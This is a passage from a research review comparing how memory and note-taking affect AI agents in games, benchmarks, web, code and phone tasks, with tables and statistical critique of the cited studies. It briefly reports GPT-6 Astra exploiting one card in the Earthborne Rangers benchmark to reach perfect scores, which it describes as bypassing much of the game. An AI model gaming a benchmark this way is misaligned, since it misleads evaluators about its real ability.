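These figures roughly separate the effect of memory from that of model strength. Opus 5.5 scored 0.09 higher than Opus 5 without notes, but the two were within 0.02 of each other with notes. Adding notes raised each model's score by at least 0.18, so on this task the gain from memory was at least twice the gain from using the newer model without notes. The older model could apparently look up much of what the newer one could work out for itself.

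Sonnet 4.6 benefited less from the same directory, partly because it read its notes before answering less than half the time. Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic added an instruction to read the notes first and to test any guess about an error, Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled, so part of the difference between generations comes from habits that a prompt can change. In the June benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 43.6% on the database in Claude Code, where earlier questions stayed in the conversation or its summary. The harnesses differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model could evidently use experience already in its context.

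Stronger models do not always benefit more from memory. Very weak models, such as Qwen in Continual-ARC, can't use it. Somewhat stronger models benefit once something makes them read and check their notes. The strongest may have little left to gain on a given task, as with GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The point at which memory helps most depends on how hard the task is for the model without help.

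### An instruction to record only failures

Anthropic also tested specific note-taking rules, one at a time. Just telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 that they had a memory directory clearly improved their performance. Both models lost most of that improvement when told to record only failures.

The database task suggests why storing only failures did badly, even though it seems suited to preventing repeated mistakes. An agent that correctly answers the question about verified purchases after three queries has learned which table holds electronics reviews and which column marks a verified purchase. Under the rule, it writes none of this down and has to find it again in the next session. Notes on wrong answers leave out what the agent learned from the questions it got right, which is much of what it needs to answer the next one.

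Anthropic concludes that telling a strong model what memory is for helps, but that telling it exactly how to use memory is unnecessary. The company now gives its frontier models only light guidance, to write a note when a user asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad rules, but good rules can still help. Continual-ARC's instruction to store checked programs produced far larger savings than any harness's default.

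One of Anthropic's own experiments also conflicts with the general advice. Claude had to write a legal brief on a company acquisition from notes it had compiled on a set of contracts. The basic instructions didn't mention that contract terms mattered most. Several agents wrote to one shared table of terms and overwrote each other's entries, and the brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude review the failure and revise the instructions. Under the new instructions, each contract got its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word, and coverage rose. These instructions were quite specific, though Claude had written them itself.

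### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic's best-known example comes from *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game that takes many hours and in which a player's badges mark progress. Each model had a folder it could read and edit. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5, a much newer model, had won four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus a main file called global.md. (Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives the newer model ten files, which presumably includes the main one.)

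Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. These files kept going out of date as the game state changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. Around step 10,000, it began a fourth set of "main" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

In its notes, Fable 5 kept goals, routes, plans for important battles and rules it had worked out. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money or map position. One rule was to change the timing of button presses after three failed attempts to catch a creature. Fable 5 had missed a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, seven times in a row, then changed its timing and caught it at once. That single catch is weak evidence for the rule because luck could explain it.

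The comparison can't show that fewer files lead to better play, because Fable 5 is a stronger model and would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 even if neither had kept notes. The same objection applies to Opus 5.5, which also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game. A fair test would hold the model fixed and change the notes, for example by giving Fable 5 the 413 files or Sonnet 3.7 the ten. Bedi's experiment with game manuals did something similar by giving a weaker model a stronger model's notes. The Pokémon runs do show that a memory store can become a burden, since those 17 steps went entirely to maintaining it.

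### Correcting a note between sessions

A wrong note is hard to correct during play because the agent reading it usually trusts it. Offline review, or dreaming, lets the model check notes against the record of what happened. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process.

In the Pokémon example, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player onto the road they came by, with no way to climb back up. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark. At some point it wrote that the building was east of the mountain, when it is actually to the west.

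The error led to others. Claude left the building, concluded that it had passed Mt. Moon and noted that this part of the game was finished. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west and left the false note uncorrected.

Anthropic continued from this point in two ways. In the first, Claude began by reviewing the folder offline, comparing the notes with the session records. It found the error and rewrote the note, then walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the other side. In the second, Claude kept the wrong note and fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop going in circles, but it received an automatic reply to continue. It retreated to an earlier town for supplies and never reached Cerulean City.

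This is a repeated failure in the strict sense, and memory caused it. The two runs began with the same model and the same folder, so the comparison is much better controlled than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5. But there was only one run on each side, and identical agents often diverge by chance. Anthropic also chose a folder it knew contained an important error. The example shows that a review can repair such a note, but not how often a routine review finds the errors that matter or damages correct notes.

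The repair worked because the session record contained the correct information. A review can therefore catch an error without waiting for new failures, which Zhou and colleagues' revocation method needs in order to detect one.

An agent might also find such an error by searching its own records as it works. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that this approach beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that adding dreaming gave strong models no further improvement. Kumar published this on the blog of Hatchery, a software vendor, so both sides of the disagreement have products to promote. The Mt. Moon runs don't settle the disagreement, because neither tested an agent that searched its old sessions during play.

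### Reviews that build a reference work

Offline review can also produce new reference material. Anthropic had Opus 5 agents build a wiki of linked pages from the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, the agents wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original documents. Anthropic then graded Claude's answers to 25 questions about the collection.

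| What Claude could use | Grading criteria met |
|---|---:|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

The wiki helped when Claude used it alongside search, but it worked poorly as a replacement. With both, Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, not counting the 128 sessions spent building the wiki.

A wiki helped more when answers were spread across several documents. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone on 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents. The wiki made no clear difference on another legal task, where each fact was usually contained in a single document. In one case, the agents summarised ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes in 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes.

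These wikis summarise documents that someone else wrote, so they are evidence that an offline pass can organise a large store, but little evidence about whether memory reduces repeated failures.

A review can also move a note into the text that the harness loads at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. This would help a model like Sonnet 4.6, which often doesn't search its notes. It also makes an error more harmful, because a wrong note then reaches every session. Claude Code limits this risk by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves mostly as an index to the other memory files.

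### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides outside evidence on frontier models. In its EBR-bench, agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based adventure game obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it from training. An agent plays the opening part of the game several times, and only the last games count towards its score. It can carry lessons forward through the notes it keeps and the summaries from compaction.

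Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no sign of learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. Newer models outscored older ones, but they did so from their first games.

The agents kept chasing objectives without first dealing with threats, so they took too much damage. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds. The agents also experimented too little. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, and the choice can double the maximum score, yet every model used a single type in at least half of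 its practice games.

Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide by an experienced player, which added between 2 and 3.5 objectives. The agents could therefore use good notes to some extent but had failed to write them. They also remained well short of the expert even with the guide, so better notes alone would not have closed the gap. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.)

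By December 2026, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that frontier models' average score had risen above the median human's, and that they occasionally matched the best human. Some of this improvement came from exploiting one card. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra used it to get perfect scores in over half its attempts. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player bypass much of the game.

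High scores could still come from stronger models rather than from practice, so Epoch now measures the effect of practice with a *learning score*. One agent plays eight practice games and then two that count. Another plays only two games, knowing that both count. Epoch takes each agent's better counted game and subtracts the second agent's result from the first's. In July the learning scores were zero or negative, within the noise. By October, Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Epoch doesn't sell these models, and its results agree with Anthropic's finding that its own newer models keep better notes.

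The learning score measures practice as a whole, including more than the effect of notes. Both agents can take notes, and both carry summaries forward when the harness compacts the conversation. The timing of compaction alone changed scores by as much as most of the learning scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the harness compacted at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the context window was nearly full. Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction, so the advantage of keeping more history depends on the model.

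Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch in July, found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in place. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals, which would have resembled an offline review. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. Epoch also tried giving agents 18 games instead of 10, but dropped the longer runs in September because the extra practice added little.

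## The same memory method on websites and in code repositories

Comparing gains from separate studies can't show whether memory helps coding agents more than web agents, because the studies use different models, memory systems and tasks. Testing one memory method on both kinds of work removes at least one of these differences. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* reports that designers tune most memory systems to a single scenario, and that there is little evidence they work in others. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide one exception in *ReasoningBank*, where they ran the same method on web tasks and software repairs.

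### How ReasoningBank turns attempts into lessons

The agent starts with an empty memory and works through a stream of tasks. Nobody tells it whether it succeeded. The memory cycle has four steps:

1. The model that runs the agent reads the finished trajectory and labels it a success or a failure.
2. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success, the prompt asks why the attempt worked. After a failure, it asks what went wrong and how to prevent it. The lessons are meant to carry over to other tasks, so the prompt discourages details of one website or query.
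3. The harness adds the lessons to the store, and never merges or deletes any.
4. When a new task arrives, the harness finds the earlier task with the most similar wording and puts its lessons into the agent's instructions. The agent has to consider at each step whether to use them.

In one example, the user of a shopping site asked when they made their first purchase. The agent without memory looked at a table of recent orders and gave the latest date. The agent with memory, which had lessons on finding a user's information, opened the full order history and found the right date.

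Retrieving lessons from one earlier task helped the agent more than retrieving lessons from four. On the shopping site, it solved 39.0% of tasks without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one task and 44.4% with lessons from four.

### Larger gains on the web

Ouyang and colleagues used three benchmarks. WebArena has 684 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues. In Mind2Web, the agent predicts each action of a recorded web session, and a task counts as solved only if every action is right.

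| Benchmark | Model | Solved without memory | Solved with memory | Gain in points | Relative gain | Average steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 | 20% | 9.7 → 8.3 |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 | 15% | 8.8 → 7.4 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 4.6 | 11% | 8.0 → 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 4.6 | 13% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
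| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 3.4 | 6% | 21.1 → 19.8 |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.5 | 45% | fixed |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 5.1% | 1.6 | 46% | fixed |
| Mind2Web, new websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.6 | 35% | fixed |
| Mind2Web, new websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 3.8% | 0.4 | 12% | fixed |
| Mind2Web, new domains | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.6 | 60% | fixed |
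| Mind2Web, new domains | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3 | 21% | fixed |

The largest relative gain in the table, 60% on Mind2Web, is only 0.6 points because the starting score was tiny. Mind2Web therefore adds little to the comparison with code.

WebArena and SWE-bench Verified are easier to compare because their starting scores are closer. Both Gemini models gained about twice as many points on WebArena as on SWE-bench Verified, and their relative gains were also larger on WebArena. For both models, memory removed about 14% of failures on WebArena and about 7% on SWE-bench Verified. The different starting scores therefore don't explain the larger gains on WebArena.

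Chance might explain the difference between the web gain and the code gain, which is just under 4 points for each model. The code gains amount to 23 and 17 extra tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues saw identical coding agents differ by up to 6 points over 500 repairs. If a fifth of tasks change outcome between two runs, roughly as in Renor's repeat of the same agent, the difference between the web and code gains has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Neither model's difference would be convincing alone, but the fact that both models show one is some evidence against chance.

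The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4.6 points on the web, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash gained on code. Only 29 tasks spanned several websites, and memory helped the three models solve one, two and one more of them, though Ouyang and colleagues stress these gains.

Memory also shortened the attempts, by 14% to 16% on the web for the Gemini models and by 6% to 9% on code. On the shopping site, successful attempts shortened more (from 6.8 steps to 4.7) than failed ones (from 8.7 to 7.3), so the agents don't seem to have saved steps by giving up early.

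All three models are now old and weak. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model used in *MemDev-Bench*, solved 73% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks without memory, so a current agent has fewer failures that memory could prevent.

### Lessons from failures and wrong verdicts

To see what failures contributed, Ouyang and colleagues also tested memory with lessons from successes only. Of the shopping site's 187 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 73 (39.0%) without memory, 87 (46.5%) with lessons from successes, and 93 (49.7%) with lessons from both successes and failures. Lessons from successes accounted for 14 of the 20 extra tasks, and the six added by lessons from failures could be noise. This fits Anthropic's finding that its models lost most of the benefit of notes when told to record only failures.

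Adding failed trajectories was less useful for two other memory methods. The success rate of Synapse, which shows the agent earlier trajectories, rose from 40.6% to 41.7%. The success rate of AWM, which extracts common workflows, fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. An agent probably needs some explanation of what went wrong before it can use a failed trajectory. The researchers ran this test only on the shopping site, so it doesn't show how much lessons from failures help in software repair.

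The researchers also didn't count repeated failures. In one case they describe, the agent's vague search returned too many products. The agent stored a lesson about narrowing searches and using filters, which then helped it avoid repeating the error. The higher success rates don't show how often stored lessons did this.

The method relies on the agent to judge whether its own attempts succeeded, and on the shopping site it was right only 72.7% of the time. For comparison, always answering "failure" would have been right for 61% of the attempts without memory. If the agent mistakes a failure for a success, it explains why the attempt worked and stores a bad strategy as a good one.

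Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of wrong verdicts by replacing the judge's verdicts with correct ones and then flipping a share of them at random. The agent's success rate was similar when 70% to 90% of verdicts were correct, and highest when all were. This suggests that the method tolerates some random errors, but a real judge's errors may not be random. A model that mistakes the table of recent orders for a complete history will probably do so every time. Retrieval by similarity would then supply the bad lesson for the tasks where it does harm. Xiong and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used a model's judgments, instead of the known answers, to decide what their hospital-records agent stored.

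### Other differences between the web and code tests

ReasoningBank's web agent read each page as an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements, of the kind that screen readers use. Because both the web agent and the repair agent worked from text rather than images, the comparison provides little evidence about visual perception, which matters for phone agents and for memories made of screenshots.

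The agents also got different feedback. A repair agent can run a project's tests and read the error, while a web agent sees only the next page, and a wrong page can look normal, as the recent orders did. Lessons may help more where feedback reveals fewer mistakes, but the agent also has less evidence there for judging its own attempt. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Code repairs took two to three times as many steps as web tasks. That extra length alone would probably make memory more useful on code, judging by *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), which describes a method that stores lessons about parts of a repair. In a run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, memory raised success on tasks of more than 28 steps from 35.5% to 44.2%, but added only 1.8 points on easy tasks. The agent did slightly worse with memory than without it over the first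 200 tasks, and the large gains came after task 300.

The remaining difference is how similar the tasks are to each other. WebArena has about 180 tasks on each of its three largest sites, and its designers made many of them by filling in templates, so a new task often needs nearly the same clicks as an old one. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, and two issues in one project can share only the codebase. ReasoningBank retrieves memories by the wording of the task, so it may also pick memories of issues that sound like the current one but have different causes.

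A newer comparison, *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026), also found differences between kinds of work. It tested ReasoningBank and three other methods with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on household, web, coding and tool-use tasks. The agents gathered experience on one set of tasks and then attempted another with their memory frozen. The main baseline was plain retrieval, in which the agent sees the full trajectories of the most similar past tasks. A method's *memory tax* is the performance it loses relative to this baseline. On web tasks, condensing long trajectories into workflows or strategies could beat plain retrieval, but on tool use, several of the methods fell behind it. The tool-use environments included AppWorld, where agents usually write code, so the difference isn't simply between tasks done in code and tasks done on screens.

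### Streams of related and unrelated tasks

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varies how tasks relate to each other. In *compositional* streams, a later task can reuse something from an earlier one, such as part of a program, a piece of evidence or a workflow. In *naive* streams, earlier work is not guaranteed to be useful. The coding tasks are short programming problems, not repairs in a repository. The table's scores come from *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on Wizwand, a website that tracks benchmark results.

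| Memory method | Accuracy on related tasks | Change from no memory | Accuracy on naive stream | Change from no memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.8% | | 44.8% | |
| MemProbe | 66.7% | +21.9 | 43.1% | −1.7 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5% | +17.7 | 39.6% | −5.2 |
| ReMem | 58.3% | +13.5 | 41.7% | −3.1 |
| DC-RS | 48.6% | +3.8 | 35.4% | −9.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4% | −0.4 | 39.6% | −5.2 |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | −1.0 | 43.8% | −1.0 |
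| AWM | 39.6% | −5.2 | 44.5% | −0.3 |

The seven memory methods gained 7.2 points on average when tasks were related and lost 3.7 when they weren't. All seven did worse than no memory on the naive stream, where tasks were unrelated. The agent without memory did equally well on both streams, so easier problems don't explain the gains on related tasks. MemProbe, Shu and colleagues' own method, stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones. Its accuracy differed by almost 24 points between the streams.

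Related tasks did not help every method. Mem0 scored the same on both streams, and AWM did worse on the related one. A memory system can benefit from related tasks only if it stores what later tasks need, which in these streams could be the code itself.

There is less evidence for research tasks, in which the agent answers difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code* lists a best accuracy of 90% on the related stream and 55% on the naive one. These are top scores rather than gains from memory, so part of the difference may come from easier questions. On unrelated tasks in ScienceWorld, Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* shows MemProbe scoring slightly higher than the agent without memory and ReMem scoring lower.

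Practice on related problems seems to help mainly with tasks that reuse it. On programming problems held back for a final test, the best method reached 71.7% after the related stream and 70.8% after the naive stream.

Task similarity could therefore easily produce a difference as small as the 4 points between ReasoningBank's web and code gains, but it is unclear whether it did. A stream in which one solution forms part of the next is an extreme case. In *MemDev-Bench*, where the related tasks were real pull requests from the same project, gains on previously failed tasks were only 1.5 to 6.3 points. Testing this explanation for ReasoningBank would require grading how closely each task resembled the one whose lessons the agent saw, then comparing web and code tasks with equal grades. Some difference might remain even then. In *ContinualSkillBench*, gains vary widely between domains and models,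 although tasks in all five domains offer chances to reuse skills.

### Code and a screen on the same tasks

*Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (Vonderhorst, Ai and colleagues, 2026) removes the problem of similarity by using the same 15 tasks to test agents through a graphical interface and a command line. The tasks were in ParaView, a program that turns scientific data into images. Agent S used the graphical interface, and Letta used the command line. Each agent attempted each task ten times with its memory on and ten times with it off, and a model scored the results from 0 to 100.

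| Agent | Route | Score without memory | Score with memory | Gain in points | Relative gain | Average time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent S with GPT-5.2 | Screen | 10.8 | 18.3 | 7.6 | 70% | 5 min 58 s → 5 min 22 s |
| Letta with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Command line | 19.1 | 30.8 | 11.7 | 61% | 2 min 35 s → 1 min 47 s |

The command-line agent gained more points, but the screen agent gained more in relative terms. The spread between runs suggests that the 4-point difference in gains has a standard error of about 5 points, so these results don't show that memory helps one agent more than the other.

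Both agents probably benefited from memory, but they repeated the same 15 tasks, so the memory could contain an earlier attempt at the same task. This is closer to retrying a task than to learning from other tasks. Vonderhorst and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer repeated failures, though they report scores, tokens and times, not how often failures were repeated. They also warn that the command-line agent can settle on a script that runs without errors but draws the wrong picture. A memory that records only whether the script ran would preserve that mistake.

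None of these studies varies memory and interface independently. Agent S and Letta differ in their models and memory designs as well as their interfaces, and Vonderhorst and colleagues caution against attributing the results to any single factor. A proper test would have one model do the same tasks through code and through a screen, with and without the same stored notes, and compare how much the notes help in each interface.

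In another experiment with the screen agents, Vonderhorst and colleagues split each task into five steps and started every step from the correct state, so that earlier errors couldn't carry over. The agents passed about 60% to 65% of steps, and the researchers concluded that the agents' main weakness was planning over many steps, more than understanding the interface. The figures don't establish this, because an agent that passes each step 60% of the time would get all five right in only about 8% of tasks (0.6⁵), even with a perfect plan. The agents failed more than a third of steps even from a correct start, which suggests trouble with perception, clicking or the operation itself.

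With memory, Agent S passed 65.2% of these steps, against 59.5% without it. That difference is well within the noise of three runs. (The published token counts and times for the two versions are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error in the table.)

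## Phone agents that try the same task again

Phone agents tap, type and swipe through apps, and they often have to remember a fact from one app to use it in another. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this and whether they do better when they can retry a failed task. Ten of the eleven agents tested worked at least partly from screenshots, whereas ReasoningBank's web agent read pages as text.

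### The tasks and the three attempts

The benchmark, published in February 2026, has 128 tasks in 26 Android apps. In one task, the agent must find the first apartment listed in Mountain View and remember its address and rent. It must then look up the address of Google's headquarters, find the travel time between the two in a transport app, and write the rent and travel time in a note. Of the tasks, 115 require the agent to remember something it saw earlier in the task, and 100 involve more than one app. A person needs 3 to 160 steps per task, with an average of 36. Each task is paired with another that uses similar apps but different details, such as an apartment in Cupertino and Apple's headquarters.

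An agent gets up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the harness restores the phone to its original state. An attempt also fails if the agent takes more than about 1.4 times as many steps as a person.

Seven of the eleven agents are harnesses built around the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four are much smaller models trained to operate screens directly. Only Agent-S2 and Mobile-Agent-E keep information between attempts, which the paper calls long-term memory. Agent-S2 writes tips from its successes and lessons from its failures, and has access to them in later attempts. Mobile-Agent-E also stores shortcuts, which are sequences of actions it can replay.

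### A grader that misses one success in five

A model decides whether each attempt succeeded. It first checks the list of actions and the last three screenshots, and accepts the attempt only if these clearly prove success. Otherwise, a model describes every step in words and a judge reads the descriptions. If the descriptions are also inconclusive, the judge requests specific earlier screenshots and must then give a verdict.

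Liu and colleagues checked the grader against human verdicts on 256 attempts at their own tasks. The version they used for the experiments was right about 82.5% of the attempts it accepted and accepted 80.0% of the real successes, for a combined F1 score of 81.2%. It missed 13 of 65 successes and accepted 11 failures (calculated from the published rates). A version that used a stronger model throughout scored 93.1% but cost three times as much. Their project page lists a score of 95.9% for the grader, but that figure comes from 78 attempts at another benchmark's tasks.

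Grading a successful first attempt as a failure matters more here than in a test with one attempt, because the harness then runs the task again. If the agent solves it a second time, it seems to have recovered from a failure, even though it succeeded both times.

### How the failure recovery rate works

The *failure recovery rate* (FRR) gives more credit for a quick recovery than for a slow one. For up to k attempts, it is

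FRR = (100% / N) × (w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + … + wₖRₖ), with wᵢ = 1/(i − 1)

Here N is the number of tasks the agent failed on its first attempt, and Rᵢ is the number it first solved on attempt i. A success on the second attempt counts fully, and one on the third counts half.

Agent-S2 solved 35 of the 128 tasks on its first attempt and failed 93. The published rates imply that it solved 12 of those 93 on the second attempt and 16 more on the third. It therefore recovered 28 of the 93 failures, or 30%, but its FRR is (12 + 16/2)/93 = 21.5% because FRR counts each third-attempt recovery as half.

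### Agents without long-term memory also recovered

Liu and colleagues' own results don't support the contrast they draw between Agent-S2's 21.5% and the 0.8% to 4.4% for agents without long-term memory. The table shows the seven agents that run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the number of recovered tasks calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Long-term memory | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three | Failures recovered | FRR |
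|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | 28 of 93 (30%) | 21.5% |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | 25 of 99 (25%) | 20.7% |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | 19 of 86 (22%) | 16.3% |
| AppAgent | No | 3.1% | 9.4% | 8 of 124 (6%) | 4.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Yes | 5.5% | 10.2% | 6 of 121 (5%) | 4.1% |
| SeeAct | No | 2.3% | 5.5% | 4 of 125 (3%) | 2.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | No | 3.1% | 3.9% | 1 of 124 (1%) | 0.8% |

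The range of 0.8% to 4.4% leaves out T3A and M3A, which also have no long-term memory. T3A's FRR is within a point of Agent-S2's, and the 5-point gap in the plain share of failures recovered is well within the noise. Mobile-Agent-E has long-term memory but recovered about as little as AppAgent, which has none. The difference between the high and low rates comes from how capable the agent was on its first attempt. An agent that solves 3% of tasks on its first attempt can't be expected to solve many more by starting from nothing again.

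The four small models had FRRs of 0% to 3.3%, but they solved at most 6.2% of tasks on the first attempt. They differ from Agent-S2 in both model and memory, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Later results on the same benchmark are similar. In *MemGUI-Agent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, without long-term memory. It solved 24.2% of the tasks on its first attempt and 46.9% within three. It therefore solved about 30% of the tasks it had first failed, the same share as Agent-S2.

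### Removing Agent-S2's memory

Liu and colleagues also ran Agent-S2 without memory on a random sample of 40 tasks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. Short-term memory here means the agent's running summary of the current attempt.

| Version of Agent-S2 | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three | Failures recovered | FRR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 11 | 18 | 7 of 29 | 15.5% |
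| Without long-term memory | 7 | 10 | 3 of 33 | 9.1% |
| Without long-term or short-term memory | 2 | 4 | 2 of 38 | 3.9% |

Within three attempts, the complete agent solved eight more tasks than the version without long-term memory, a gap of 20 percentage points. Half of that gap appeared on the first attempt, before either version could learn from failing the same task. Lessons from other tasks, perhaps from a task's twin, could explain this early lead. Luck could also explain it, since all four of the extra first-attempt successes were on easy tasks.

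The evidence that memory helps an agent recover comes from the other four tasks. If memory made no difference to recovery, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in ten. The test therefore suggests a larger benefit from long-term memory than the comparison between different agents does. However, the test is too small to establish that there is a benefit, and it doesn't count repeated failures.

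Changing M3A's memory within an attempt had a clearer effect. M3A normally works from a summary of its earlier steps. When Liu and colleagues instead kept the whole conversation in Gemini's long context window, M3A's first-attempt success rate on all 128 tasks rose from 32.8% to 51.6%, which is higher than Agent-S2's success rate after three attempts.

### Time, steps and tokens

| Agent | Steps compared with a person's | Seconds per step | Tokens per step | Cost per step |
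|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-S2 | 0.86 | 27.5 | 41,760 | $0.052 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 0.98 | 38.7 | 56,400 | $0.071 |
| T3A | 0.83 | 14.7 | 14,000 | $0.018 |
| M3A | 0.80 | 14.5 | 12,960 | $0.016 |
| AppAgent | 1.22 | 33.9 | 6,640 | $0.008 |
| SeeAct | 0.99 | 16.3 | 10,720 | $0.013 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 0.94 | 28.8 | 54,720 | $0.068 |

These figures cover up to three attempts per task, and the step ratio includes only solved tasks. Agent-S2 solved two more tasks in total than M3A, but it took nearly twice as long per step and used more than three times as many tokens. It completed the tasks it solved in no fewer steps.

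Long-term memory may not be the reason Agent-S2 used so many tokens per step, since Mobile-Agent-V2 has no long-term memory and used even more. Liu and colleagues didn't report Agent-S2's token use without long-term memory, so their figures don't show how much of it came from the memory and how much from the rest of the harness.

They also recalculated the results with a limit of 9,507 tokens for each step a person would need. Agent-S2's success rate within three attempts fell from 49.2% to zero, and M3A's fell from 47.7% to 21.9%. Agent-S2's score of zero follows almost directly from the limit. It uses more than four times 9,507 tokens for each step it takes, so it would have to finish a task in less than a quarter of the steps a person would need.

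### Information lost during an attempt

Liu and colleagues sorted 1,265 failed attempts by cause. That total equals the number of first attempts that failed across the eleven agents, so the analysis describes what goes wrong before an agent has any record of the task. It doesn't show which failures persist after a retry.

About 72% of the failures were timeouts. In one, an agent had to save a recording under a new name. It deleted the old name one character at a time, with a separate tap for each, and ran out of steps. The researchers sorted 343 of the other failures into five types:

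- In a *partial memory hallucination*, the agent keeps some of the information it needs and loses or invents the rest. One agent saw share prices of $169.92 for NVIDIA and $226.91 for Apple. It remembered NVIDIA's price correctly but used $143.92 for Apple's.
- In a *process memory hallucination*, the agent loses track of the task. It finds the chart it was looking for, then declares the task finished without writing the note that the chart was for.
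- In an *output memory hallucination*, the agent goes through the right steps but gets the information wrong in its final answer. M3A opened two lists of nine apps each, then copied only four names from one and seven from the other.
- A *knowledge deficiency* is a gap in what the agent knows about the phone, as when it opened Google Calendar instead of an app called N Calendar.
- In an *intent misunderstanding*, the agent misinterprets the instruction. It was supposed to stay on the page of whichever Wikipedia edition had more articles. It worked out that this was the English one but stopped on the German page.

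The types overlap. An output hallucination retains none of the required information by the paper's definition, but M3A copied 11 of 18 names in the example.

On average across agents, the three kinds of memory hallucination made up 58.9% of the failures that weren't timeouts. These are errors in what an agent remembers within a single attempt. A record that the last attempt used the wrong price for Apple doesn't supply the right one, and a stored price may be out of date by the next attempt. A note could still help indirectly, for instance by reminding the agent to write down each price as soon as it sees it. But Agent-S2, which can store such lessons, had the highest rate of partial hallucinations of any agent (58.2% in one part of the paper and 66.7% in another). This may be partly because Agent-S2 seldom timed out, so more of its attempts lasted long enough to fail in this way.

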